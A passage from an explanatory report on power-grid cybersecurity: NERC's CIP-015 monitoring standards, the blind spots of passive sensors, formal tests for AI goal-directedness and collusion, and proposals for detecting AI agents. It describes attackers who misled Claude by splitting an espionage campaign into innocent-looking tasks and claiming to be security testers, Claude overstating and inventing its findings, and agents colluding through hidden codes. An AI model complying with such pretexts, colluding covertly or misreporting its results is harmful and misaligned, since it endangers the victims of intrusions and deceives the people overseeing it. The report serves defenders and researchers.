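A detector needs data, and many plants collect little from inside their own networks. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, has ordered the larger electricity companies to start collecting more. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which drafts mandatory grid standards for FERC to approve, wrote the standard, CIP-015-1. It covers network traffic, which can reveal an intruder before they interfere with the physical process.

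### Past the boundary

Earlier grid standards concentrated on the "electronic security perimeter", the border around a network that contains important control systems, and required companies to look for malicious traffic crossing it. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (January 2023) called this a gap because some attacks bypass the border. Once inside, an intruder could move between devices unnoticed. Suppliers and employees with authorized access posed a similar risk.

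NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024) compares internal monitoring to security staff watching hallway cameras in a secure building. A guard at the entrance checks each visitor's pass, but only the cameras would show a visitor with a valid pass trying every office door.

Engineers call traffic between devices inside the border "east-west" traffic. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), which approved the standard that June, cites a NIST estimate that more than 75 per cent of network traffic is now east-west. The estimate comes from a guide to company networks, so the share in a substation may be quite different. FERC also cited a test in which a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into an organisation's network and avoided detection partly because the organisation monitored too little of it.

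### Collect, detect, evaluate, keep

Under NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a company first chooses where to collect network traffic and documents its reasons. In a control centre that runs 200 substations, it might attach a sensor to the switch between the SCADA servers and the substations, because most commands pass through it.

The company then needs a way to detect anomalies in that traffic. It could record which devices normally communicate, so that an alarm goes off if the computer that manages the door badges contacts a SCADA server. Somebody must evaluate the anomaly and decide what to do. They might find that a technician was updating the badge system, or they might start the incident response plan.

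The company must keep the data on each anomaly at least until it has finished acting on that anomaly. It must also protect the data from unauthorised deletion or changes, since an intruder may try to remove the evidence.

The standard sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. FERC wanted to give companies flexibility, which is reasonable because a method written into a rule in 2024 might be outdated by the time the rule applied. But auditors check compliance using a company's documents, so they can confirm that a detector exists and that somebody reviews its alarms, but they can't easily confirm that it would catch an intruder.

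The rule on keeping data has a larger weakness, which is that NERC allows companies to discard traffic that is not relevant to a detected anomaly. If an intruder spends months looking like an ordinary administrator, as at Littleton, the early traffic may be gone by the time anyone becomes suspicious. Similarly, if small changes at forty sites each look normal, no site has to keep the data that would show how similar the changes were. The standard also doesn't require companies to send anything to FERC or NERC, so comparing activity between companies would need some other arrangement.

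### Deadlines from 2028 to 2031

When FERC approved CIP-015-1, it also told NERC to extend the monitoring to systems outside the perimeter that control or monitor access to it, such as login servers, remote-access gateways and the computers that control door locks. An intruder who takes over a login server can enter the perimeter as a trusted user. NERC's revised version, CIP-015-2, won 87 per cent approval in an industry ballot, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved CIP-015-2 on August 10, 2026.

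Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives the resulting schedule:

| From | What companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Networks inside the perimeter at control centres and their backups |
| October 1, 2029 | Access systems outside the perimeter at those centres; CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| October 1, 2030 | The remaining medium-impact systems with outside connections, such as those at substations and power stations |
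| October 1, 2031 | Access systems for those remaining sites |

The approval order took effect immediately, which led some companies to think the deadlines had moved. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) explains that the deadlines had not changed, because NERC had tied them to the schedule for CIP-015-1.

FERC first proposed requiring internal monitoring in January 2022, almost seven years before any company will have to have it. Companies can start earlier, and some have. The schedule is long partly because companies need to plan outages at substations, but the AI models that intruders might use are changing faster. None of the models in Booz Allen's 2026 tests existed when FERC made its proposal.

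### The sites that fall outside

CIP-015-1 covers systems whose loss or misuse would have a high impact on the grid, and medium-impact systems that someone can reach from outside over an ordinary two-way network connection. FERC expected the standard to affect about 400 of the 1,636 US companies that must follow its cybersecurity standards. Small companies do not usually own such systems, so a utility the size of Littleton's would probably not have to monitor its internal network.

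Most control systems on the grid have a low-impact rating. NERC counted the sites for its 2024 study but removed the figures from the public version because they could help someone plan an attack. Devices on local distribution networks have no rating because federal grid standards do not cover those networks. These devices would normally include rooftop solar inverters like those that disconnected in Spain. A commenter called OpenPolicy asked FERC to include Internet of Things systems (everyday devices with a network connection), but the commission said this was beyond the scope of its decision.

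The rule reaches further than one would expect from the number of companies. If one control centre commands 200 small substations, an intruder who uses the centre to operate them has to send the commands across a monitored network. The intruders in Poland instead reached the wind and solar farms' own equipment, and similar farms in the United States would probably be low-impact.

The ratings also treat each site separately. Suppose a region has one power station of 1,500 megawatts and 30 wind farms of 50 megawatts each. Stopping all the farms would remove as much power as stopping the station, but each farm's rating depends only on its own 50 megawatts. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) identified such coordinated attacks as a risk to the grid, and the 2024 study concluded that such an attack could do as much harm as one on a medium- or high-impact system.

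Small sites often share suppliers and equipment. NERC found in 2019 that more than half of generation sites allowed third parties electronic access. A large company may also have hundreds of substations with similar equipment, so an intruder who has learned to operate one would find the others easier to operate.

In some cases the point of control may not have a correct impact rating. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that FERC's auditors found affiliates and vendors controlling the combined output of several generators. They also flagged shared control centres rated low-impact, as well as the access companies give AI tools. If a vendor's control room controls 50 solar farms, someone who takes it over can act on all of them at once, whatever each farm's rating.

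### Cost and proportion

Five electricity trade associations supported CIP-015-1 but opposed extending it beyond the perimeter. They argued that companies should use their limited money, equipment and staff on the most critical networks. They also expected that different networks would need different tools, and that this would produce more false alarms and wear out the people reading them.

FERC replied that the associations had given no evidence for their claim about inefficient spending. It added that two of the three cybersecurity incidents in NERC's latest annual report were attempts to break into access systems outside the perimeter. This is good evidence for the extension, although three incidents is a small sample and includes only those that somebody noticed and reported.

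FERC's answer on false alarms is weaker. It suggested that companies could set thresholds and baselines so that they received alerts only about traffic with signs of malicious intent. But traffic rarely shows intent, and raising the threshold also means missing more attacks.

FERC estimated that the paperwork for CIP-015-1 would take each affected company 340 hours a year for the first three years, at a cost of about $29,000 a year. That does not include the sensors or the people who investigate alarms, which are likely to cost much more.

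The cost argument is stronger for low-impact sites because there are so many of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Directs NERC to Study Bulk Electric System's Internal Cybersecurity Gaps* (2023) notes that FERC considered most of NERC's concerns about complexity resolved once it had left these sites out. NERC's later study found that internal monitoring was the most effective way to cover both supplier attacks and insiders, but it recommended a phased approach because many sites would need new equipment or a redesigned network, and a sudden rise in demand could create shortages of sensors and qualified staff.

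NERC also warned that a premature rule might discourage companies from modernising. Internal monitoring requirements do not cover older serial connections, so a company could limit its duties by keeping them. NERC wanted companies to begin with inventories of their devices and maps of their networks. That order makes sense because an analyst who does not know which devices a site contains will struggle to recognise one that does not belong. But delaying monitoring also leaves the risk of a coordinated attack in place for longer.

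In March 2026, FERC approved a more limited standard for low-impact sites, CIP-003-11. It requires companies to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious communications to and from systems with outside connections. According to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), the standard applies to all 1,673 companies then on NERC's register. FERC estimated that each of the 406 small companies would spend about $34,000, including three years of paperwork.

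Two members of the public objected that this was not enough. Tammer Haddad criticised a "detection-only approach" and asked FERC to require companies to respond to what they detected, and for shared security centres to help small utilities. Michael Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and measures to stop intruders moving between systems. FERC answered that companies must already have incident response plans for these sites, and that NERC was working on further guidance.

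Monitoring under CIP-003-11 could catch an intruder who sends the same malicious program to many small sites, if the detector recognises the program. But it covers the boundary of each site and not the network inside, the same gap that led FERC to require internal monitoring at larger sites.

### What a passive sensor misses

Companies usually monitor operational technology (OT) networks passively. This is safe for old equipment, but some activity never reaches the sensor, and some of the activity that does looks normal.

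A sensor receives traffic only from the points where it is connected. Suppose three PLCs share a small switch inside a cabinet, and the sensor is on the plant's main switch. The sensor can record messages between the PLCs and the control room, but not messages among the three PLCs, which never leave the cabinet. It also can't record the traffic when a technician plugs a laptop directly into one of the PLCs. The laptop's logs could show what the technician did, and engineers could compare the PLC's program with a trusted copy. NERC also describes software-defined networking, in which an administrator specifies which devices may communicate and the network blocks everything else. Such a network can log traffic and report attempts to break the rules, even at switches without a separate sensor.

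Serial links are another gap in monitoring. A serial link is a simple connection, often a cable between two devices, without the network addresses that most monitoring products rely on. NERC says that available products mainly suit Ethernet and internet-style networks, and that the new monitoring requirements do not cover serial communications. To explain how it counted sites, NERC's study uses a hypothetical company with 200 low-impact sites, 150 of which use only serial links. A network sensor would be of no use at those 150. The gap matters less than its size suggests because serial links make remote intrusion harder. The equipment at each end may keep a log of commands, and process data would show whether a breaker or valve had moved.

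Mobile links can bypass a plant's sensors. This happened at the smaller Polish heating plant, where the phone company's connection logs supplied some of the missing information. NERC exempts the communication links between separate perimeters from CIP-015-1, so companies have to look for suspicious traffic at both ends of those links.

Encryption hides the content of messages from both intruders and sensors. As with household devices, traffic patterns remain visible, so a sensor could detect an unfamiliar computer contacting a breaker, but not a familiar one sending an unusual command. To find such a command, the company would need the command log from the SCADA server or the breaker's controller, where the message is no longer encrypted. Encryption is usually worth this loss of visibility if somebody keeps those logs.

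Even when a sensor reads a valid command correctly, it may not show who sent it or why. Commands sent at an unusual time or in an unusual order might raise an alarm. Otherwise, the best check is to compare the command with a separate record, such as a work order or, for an AI agent, its instructions and a log of its actions.

Passive monitoring also can't show what a silent device contains. Triton's implant waited in the safety controller's memory for a particular message, and while it waited there was no traffic to detect. A sensor in the right place could have recorded the intruders installing the implant, but one added a week later would have missed it. Querying the controller about which program it is running would be more reliable, but an unexpected query can make some old devices fail. Engineers can check such a device during a planned stoppage, when a failure does less harm. Between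 stoppages, they have to rely on records from the engineering computers that can change its program, and on independent sensors that measure what the equipment is doing.

### How many operators have monitoring, and how soon they notice

Dragos reports that only 46 per cent of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. It published the figure in a post about CIP-015-2 but did not give the number of environments, their industries or its definition of "adequate". The companies assessed were presumably Dragos's clients, and companies that pay for a security assessment probably take more care than average, which would make the figure too high for industry as a whole. On the other hand, Dragos sells monitoring and has a reason to set a demanding standard. The figure suggests that inadequate monitoring was common even among companies that had asked an outside specialist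 for an assessment.

In the cases from earlier sections, detection took about three months at the Saudi refinery and about nine at both Littleton and the larger Polish heating plant. These intrusions were serious enough to become public, so they are a poor guide to the average detection time.

More monitoring might not have shortened all of these delays, since the larger Polish plant already had software that raised alerts and nobody dealt with them.

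## Tests for goals and for coordination between agents

An operator who deals with every alert still has to judge the purpose of the activity behind each one. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define goal-directed behaviour precisely enough to test for it, first in single systems and more recently in groups.

### The intentional stance

Most of this work starts from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), which describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. From the design stance, you assume that it works as its maker intended, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the intentional stance, you treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example,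 a chess position may allow a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the others.

For Dennett, having beliefs and desires amounts to being reliably predictable in this way. One objection is that the stance fits anything, since we could say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to match. Similarly, an overseer who sees the forty water tanks fill early and concludes that something wants them to fill early has only redescribed her records. The supposed goal has to help her predict something she didn't already know, such as what will happen after she restores the old schedule.

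He also considers Martians who could predict people particle by particle and so would not need the stance. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but they would miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. An overseer of many devices is looking for this kind of pattern, in which different commands in different places lead to the same result.

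The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett accepts it as a minimal example of a system with beliefs and desires, although he notes that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that talk of goals should unite behaviour that no single mechanistic explanation does. An animal meets this condition because it seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A thermostat closes one switch for one reason, so a description of the switch covers everything it does.

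### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They use "device" for a system that is best described by a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, and "agent" for one that is best described by a goal. Given a record of inputs and outputs,

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the recorded outputs under the agent hypotheses, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the corresponding probability under the device hypotheses. The formula is Bayes' rule with even prior odds.

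One experiment compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that choose the next move from the previous move and whatever is in the square ahead. Both allowed for mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses explained the record about 270 million times better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses did about 940 times better. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the calculation still strongly favoured an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

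But an agent can also look like a device. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the calculation assumed a single goal throughout, it strongly favoured the device explanation. It favoured the agent explanation only after Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change. A triangle heading for a fifth place that was not on their list could presumably have been mistaken for a device too.

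They put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. They accept this result because they think the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

Of the formal tests, this one's requirements are the easiest for an overseer to meet, because she does not have to interfere with the system. The test does require a full record of what the system sensed and did, a list of possible goals, and a model of the surroundings good enough to work out the best action towards each goal. The operator of a single water tank has most of that. But when an AI on a distant server controls scattered devices, an important part of the record is missing. The AI's inputs are whatever it read before sending its commands, and the valves and routers do not record that.

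### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly placed to reduce the flow, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects.

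Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Suppose the experimenters now put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time and let the mouse find this out. If it starts going left, its behaviour depended on the consequences. In general, the experimenters hold everything else fixed and check whether

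P(rule | do(w)) ≠ P(rule | do(w′))

The "rule" is how the system chooses its actions, and w and w′ are two ways the world could respond to them. "Do" means the experimenters impose the change instead of waiting for it to happen.

Further experiments can separate ends from means. The mouse should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenters then stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop caring about the ice, because its position was only a means to get the cheese.

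A thermostat alone fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same of most AI systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to changed consequences while the finished system generally does not.

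This answer is hard for an overseer to use, because the overseer sees only the finished system. It may matter less for current AI agents, because an agent that reads the results of its commands can change its approach without retraining.

A bigger difficulty is that the observer must change how the world responds, make the change noticeable to the system, and watch for long enough to see new behaviour. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to show when observation alone would be enough. A water company can make small changes at its own tank, but it can't let a town run out of water as a test. Nobody can run such tests on thousands of routers in other people's homes.

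### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. It measures how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = maxₘ E[ Σ ( log m(choice | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Each m is a model of how a system would behave if it pursued the goal with a given degree of success and were otherwise as random as possible. The number of options at each decision is n. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum selects the model that best predicts that behaviour.

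Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives this choice a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of that model's predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose choices cannot affect the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is unlikely to miss every time by accident.

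Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. On a larger grid, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the target was one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four squares. Similarly, if nearly any way of running the pumps would fill a tank by morning, finding it full every morning is poor evidence that anything is trying to fill it.

One of the paper's theorems could help an overseer who does not know a system's final goal. If the system influences next week's goal only through tomorrow's state of things, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the goal. She could therefore look for evidence of goal-directedness in the intermediate state. But the theorem requires her to measure everything through which the influence passes, and with scattered devices she would probably measure only some of it.

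A thermostat that always switches correctly would do as well on each decision as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so they don't need to exclude thermostats. They also say that nobody can calculate MEG from observation alone, because the observer has to be able to try other behaviour in the same surroundings and measure the results. A company with a good simulator of its own plant might be able to do this, but no overseer has a simulator of all the homes and substations an intruder might be using.

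*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It identifies conceptual and technical problems in this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett had already answered a similar complaint about his own view by arguing that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective fact. That is probably enough for an overseer, who needs to know what will happen next more than she needs to know what the intruder really is.

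### Deciding what counts as the system

All three formal tests require someone to choose in advance what to examine. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how much the choice matters. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds the thermometer from it, and the readings turn out right or wrong. If the model includes all three stages, their method identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the goal. They consider each answer reasonable for the model that produced it.

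MEG has the same weakness. Any fully predictable system counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, which is uninformative. A system that aims at something nobody measured may also score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence of goals that the chosen measurements provide, and warn that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goals.

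For scattered devices, detecting coordination may be the hardest part of the problem. A test on one valve would show only that it obeys commands, even if something was directing forty such valves, and the overseer does not know beforehand which forty belong together. Kenton and colleagues report that their method merges a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share a goal. This fault would matter little to the overseer, who would want to know that forty valves were serving one goal even if the method could not determine how many agents were behind them.

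A capable agent may also be harder to detect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as AI systems improve, because behaving well can be useful to a system with other goals. An AI agent that kept a water tank at the right level would look just like the controller it had replaced. Examining the model's internals might help, but the tank's overseer does not have access to the model.

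Developers can test an agent directly. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, which courts and philosophers have long used to infer intent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their scale for purpose gives 0 to a purely reactive system, 1 to a system that can state a goal but is easily diverted from it, and 2 to a system that keeps its goal within a single context. The evaluator has to give the system tasks and try to divert it, which is possible in a laboratory but not when the only contact with the system is through a device such as a valve.

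### Ten agents and a hidden number

Group tests check whether several agents are working as a unit. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

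If all ten agents reason identically, they usually fail. Suppose the target is 253. Ten guesses of 25 add up to 250 and ten of 26 add up to 260, so the group swings between too low and too high. To succeed, the agents have to take different roles without arranging it, for example with seven guessing 25 and three guessing 26.

Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, the agents received only the rules and some advice on guessing. In the second, each agent also had a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might guess.

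The central measure is synergy, the information that two agents provide together but not separately. A stairway light with a switch at each end is a simple example. The position of one switch does not tell you whether the light is on, but the positions of both do. Riedl took each pair of agents, i and j, and divided up the information that their current guesses give about their next ones:

I(i, j; next) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

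Uᵢ is the information that only agent i provides, Uⱼ is the information that only agent j provides, R is the information that either would provide alone, and S is the synergy. A group's synergy is the median over all its pairs of agents. To check whether the synergy arose by chance, Riedl compared it with the synergy in shuffled versions of the same data.

About 32 per cent of the groups showed significant synergy, which was less common in the third condition (18 per cent) than in the first (37 per cent). The third condition differed from the others in alignment. It was the only one in which the current guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the whole group's next error. Its agents also had the most distinct and stable roles. Riedl concludes that the groups in the third condition had become integrated units, while the others were closer to collections of individuals.

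However, groups in the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often they found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. The results also depend on the method. When guesses were sorted into three levels instead of two, only the third condition passed a comparison with simulated agents that ignore one another, but it was also the only one to fail a simpler check that removed trends over time.

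An overseer would also need every device's actions in order, with a reliable clock, and would have to know which devices to group. The alignment measure uses the group's error, which Riedl could calculate only by knowing the target. On another test of synergy, only 3.5 per cent of groups gave a significant result individually, fewer than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. The evidence on that test came from pooling hundreds of groups, and an overseer may have only one.

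Synergy is also not evidence of a goal. Riedl notes that it occurs in very simple systems, such as models of contagion, and in the Spanish blackout devices acted together with no coordinator. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) endorses this way of testing for checking claims that groups of AI agents are more than the sum of their parts, not for finding hidden groups.

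### Looking for secret cooperation

Several papers from 2026 address covert cooperation between agents, which is closer to an overseer's problem. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring what agents tell each other from monitoring outcomes, such as prices or resource use, for suspiciously stable patterns. An overseer of devices can more easily monitor outcomes, but stable patterns can arise without any agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites German petrol stations whose margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software, although the programs had no way to communicate.

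In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) tests for a secret code by rewording messages. In a simulated market, the first letter of one seller's message told another seller whether to lower its price. Rewording the message without changing its meaning should affect an agent that is reading the code much more than an uninvolved one. The difference between the two was 0.59 when the sellers used only the code, and close to zero in the three conditions without it. The test does not detect collusion between sellers who share a reward and so need no code. The overseer must also be able to change the messages. She could do that between AI agents on her own system, but a command to open a valve 40% of the way cannot be reworded without changing its meaning.

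*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) examines the models' internals instead, which again suits developers better than plant operators. It also notes that the usual definition of collusion requires a victim among the agents, and that no agent was worse off in the Hugging Face incident. A detector built strictly on that definition might therefore miss agents that cooperate to harm someone outside their group.

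*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) makes assumptions closer to an overseer's actual position, because its method needs no access to other organisations' models. It also gives a theory of when detecting collusion this way must fail. However, it covers AI agents that share infrastructure and use software tools, not the controllers those agents might operate.

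Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Riedl report experiments on small grids and in a guessing game, but none on industrial or household devices. Thermostats appear only in thought experiments. Even for AI agents in general, *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) lists inferring a system's strategy from its sequence of actions as a goal for future research.

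## Agent identifiers, decoys and shared alerts

A valve command does not show whether an AI agent sent it, so most proposals for detecting agents would gather evidence elsewhere. The most detailed proposals are in a May 2026 report by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report covers AI agents that attack computer networks of every kind, not only those that run critical infrastructure.

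They want governments and companies to make detection a priority because other countermeasures depend on it. Nobody can repair the damage from a break-in or shut down a hostile agent's servers without finding them first. Policymakers also have almost no data on how often such attacks happen.

### Why no single observer will see enough

Detectors depend on repeated behaviour. Defenders learn to recognise the habits of human crews, but an agent can vary what it does and may not form habits. In 2025, Google's analysts documented malware written to use an AI model to replace all of its own code every hour.

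Attackers may also spread an operation over several models, cloud companies and tools, so each company sees only a few requests that look harmless. Agents can attack many places at once because they are limited mainly by computing power, rather than by the number of skilled people available, as a human crew is. Most bodies that share warnings cover a single industry or country. If agents attacked a hospital, a bank and a waterworks in three countries on the same afternoon, three separate bodies would probably each open a case.

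In the example of the forty water tanks, the evidence might be split between the AI company and the tanks' operators. The company might see one of its agents send forty similar commands but not know whether the operators had asked for them. Each operator would know that she hadn't asked for any commands, but would see only one tank.

### The campaign that Anthropic detected

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

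People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, and told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences.

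The campaign's duration gave it away. At its peak it made thousands of requests, sustaining several operations per second, which no person could do by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for someone to read. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities.

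Each victim could at best have noticed an intruder in its own network. Anthropic could connect the targets because the same Anthropic customers were attacking all of them. Being able to make such connections is a large advantage for an overseer of scattered devices, who otherwise has to guess which devices are acting together.

The provider's records still need checking against the victims' own, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The campaign's targets included chemical manufacturers, but Anthropic describes no attempt to reach a plant's controllers.

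Mittelsteadt and colleagues criticise Anthropic for publishing no evidence for attributing the attack to China and for not explaining how it measured Claude's share of the work, which it put at 80 to 90 per cent. It is unclear whether that figure includes the work of building the attack software. For example, if Claude did 900 hours of work and the operators did 100, Claude's share would be 90 per cent. If the operators had also spent 1,000 hours building the software, including those hours would reduce Claude's share to 45 per cent.

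A later Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the company says these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones. Provider-side monitoring catches some serious operations, but nobody outside the company can tell what share it misses, and the company may not know either.

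### Where the provider's view ends

Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude. When the intruder at Monterrey divided the work between Claude and OpenAI's models, each company held part of the record. In tests reported in *Magnet* (2026), some models refused less often when misuse was spread over separate sessions, which supports monitoring everything a customer does rather than each conversation separately. But that monitoring still covers only the customer's activity with one company.

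Anybody can download an open-weight model, and attackers who run one on their own hardware leave no records with a provider. If they rent servers, the cloud company may notice unusually heavy computing. In some attacks, the intruders used an open model for simpler work and a commercial one for the hardest steps, so a provider could still see part of the operation. Providers will see less as open models improve, because attackers will need commercial ones less. In April 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.6 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.

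### How much a little more detection is worth

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose "detection-in-depth", which combines many partial detectors run by different organisations. They argue from a mathematical model that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers attackers who learn from their failures.

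In the model, an attacker has to get past n defences, such as logins and firewalls. Each attempt on a defence succeeds with probability p, and that defence then stays broken for that attacker. The attacker therefore fails (1 − p)/p times per defence on average. Each attempt goes undetected with probability u. With N attackers, the probability that at least one gets past everything undetected is

L = 1 − (1 − uⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ᐟᵖ)ᴺ

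In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences, and each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break. The defender detects 5 per cent of attempts. An attacker fails 19 times on average at each defence, or 285 times in all, and the chance of never being noticed is 0.95²⁸⁵, about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds is a little over 4 per cent.

Lohn also gives the result for a detection rate of 10 per cent. The other rows here come from the same formula, with everything except the detection rate unchanged:

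| Attempts detected | Chance that at least one attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2% | Almost certain |
| 4% | 59% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | About 1 in 100 million |

Raising the detection rate from 5 to 6 per cent cuts the risk about twentyfold, which supports the claim about modest improvements. A fall from 5 to 4 per cent raises the risk about thirteenfold, so a defender who slightly overestimates her detection rate could badly underestimate her risk. Doubling the number of attackers at a detection rate of 5 per cent only roughly doubles the risk.

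These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The model gives every attempt the same chance of detection, whatever happened on earlier attempts, but real detectors have blind spots, such as the replayed readings that every detector in Blakely's comparison missed. If one attacker in 1,000 used a method that the defender's detectors never flag, 100 of the 100,000 attackers would get through. Lohn also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, and that a defender who detects an attacker finds and repairs everything that attacker broke. The model also ignores that a repair made after one attack can stop other attackers, which makes it too pessimistic in that respect.

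Lohn finds that doubling the number of defences, or the number of attempts needed to break each one, helps about as much as doubling the detection rate, so the model gives no reason to prefer detection over other defences. Its results are much less reassuring for household devices. A router with two defences of the same strength would let a single attacker through undetected about 14 per cent of the time.

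### Identifiers for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose five mechanisms, one of which is an identifier that an agent presents to every service it deals with, like a number plate. The identifier would have a cryptographic signature to make it hard to forge, and would come with information about the agent's operator, model and permissions. A registry would record which identifiers are valid.

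Their example is an imaginary hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The agent starts requesting a patient's past records, which its declared permissions do not cover. The insurer blocks it and contacts the hospital, whose logs show that a malicious instruction had hijacked the agent. Similarly, a water company could notice if a contractor's agent with permission to read pump data tried to change a tank's target level. An old PLC probably could not check the identifier, so a gateway in front of it would have to.

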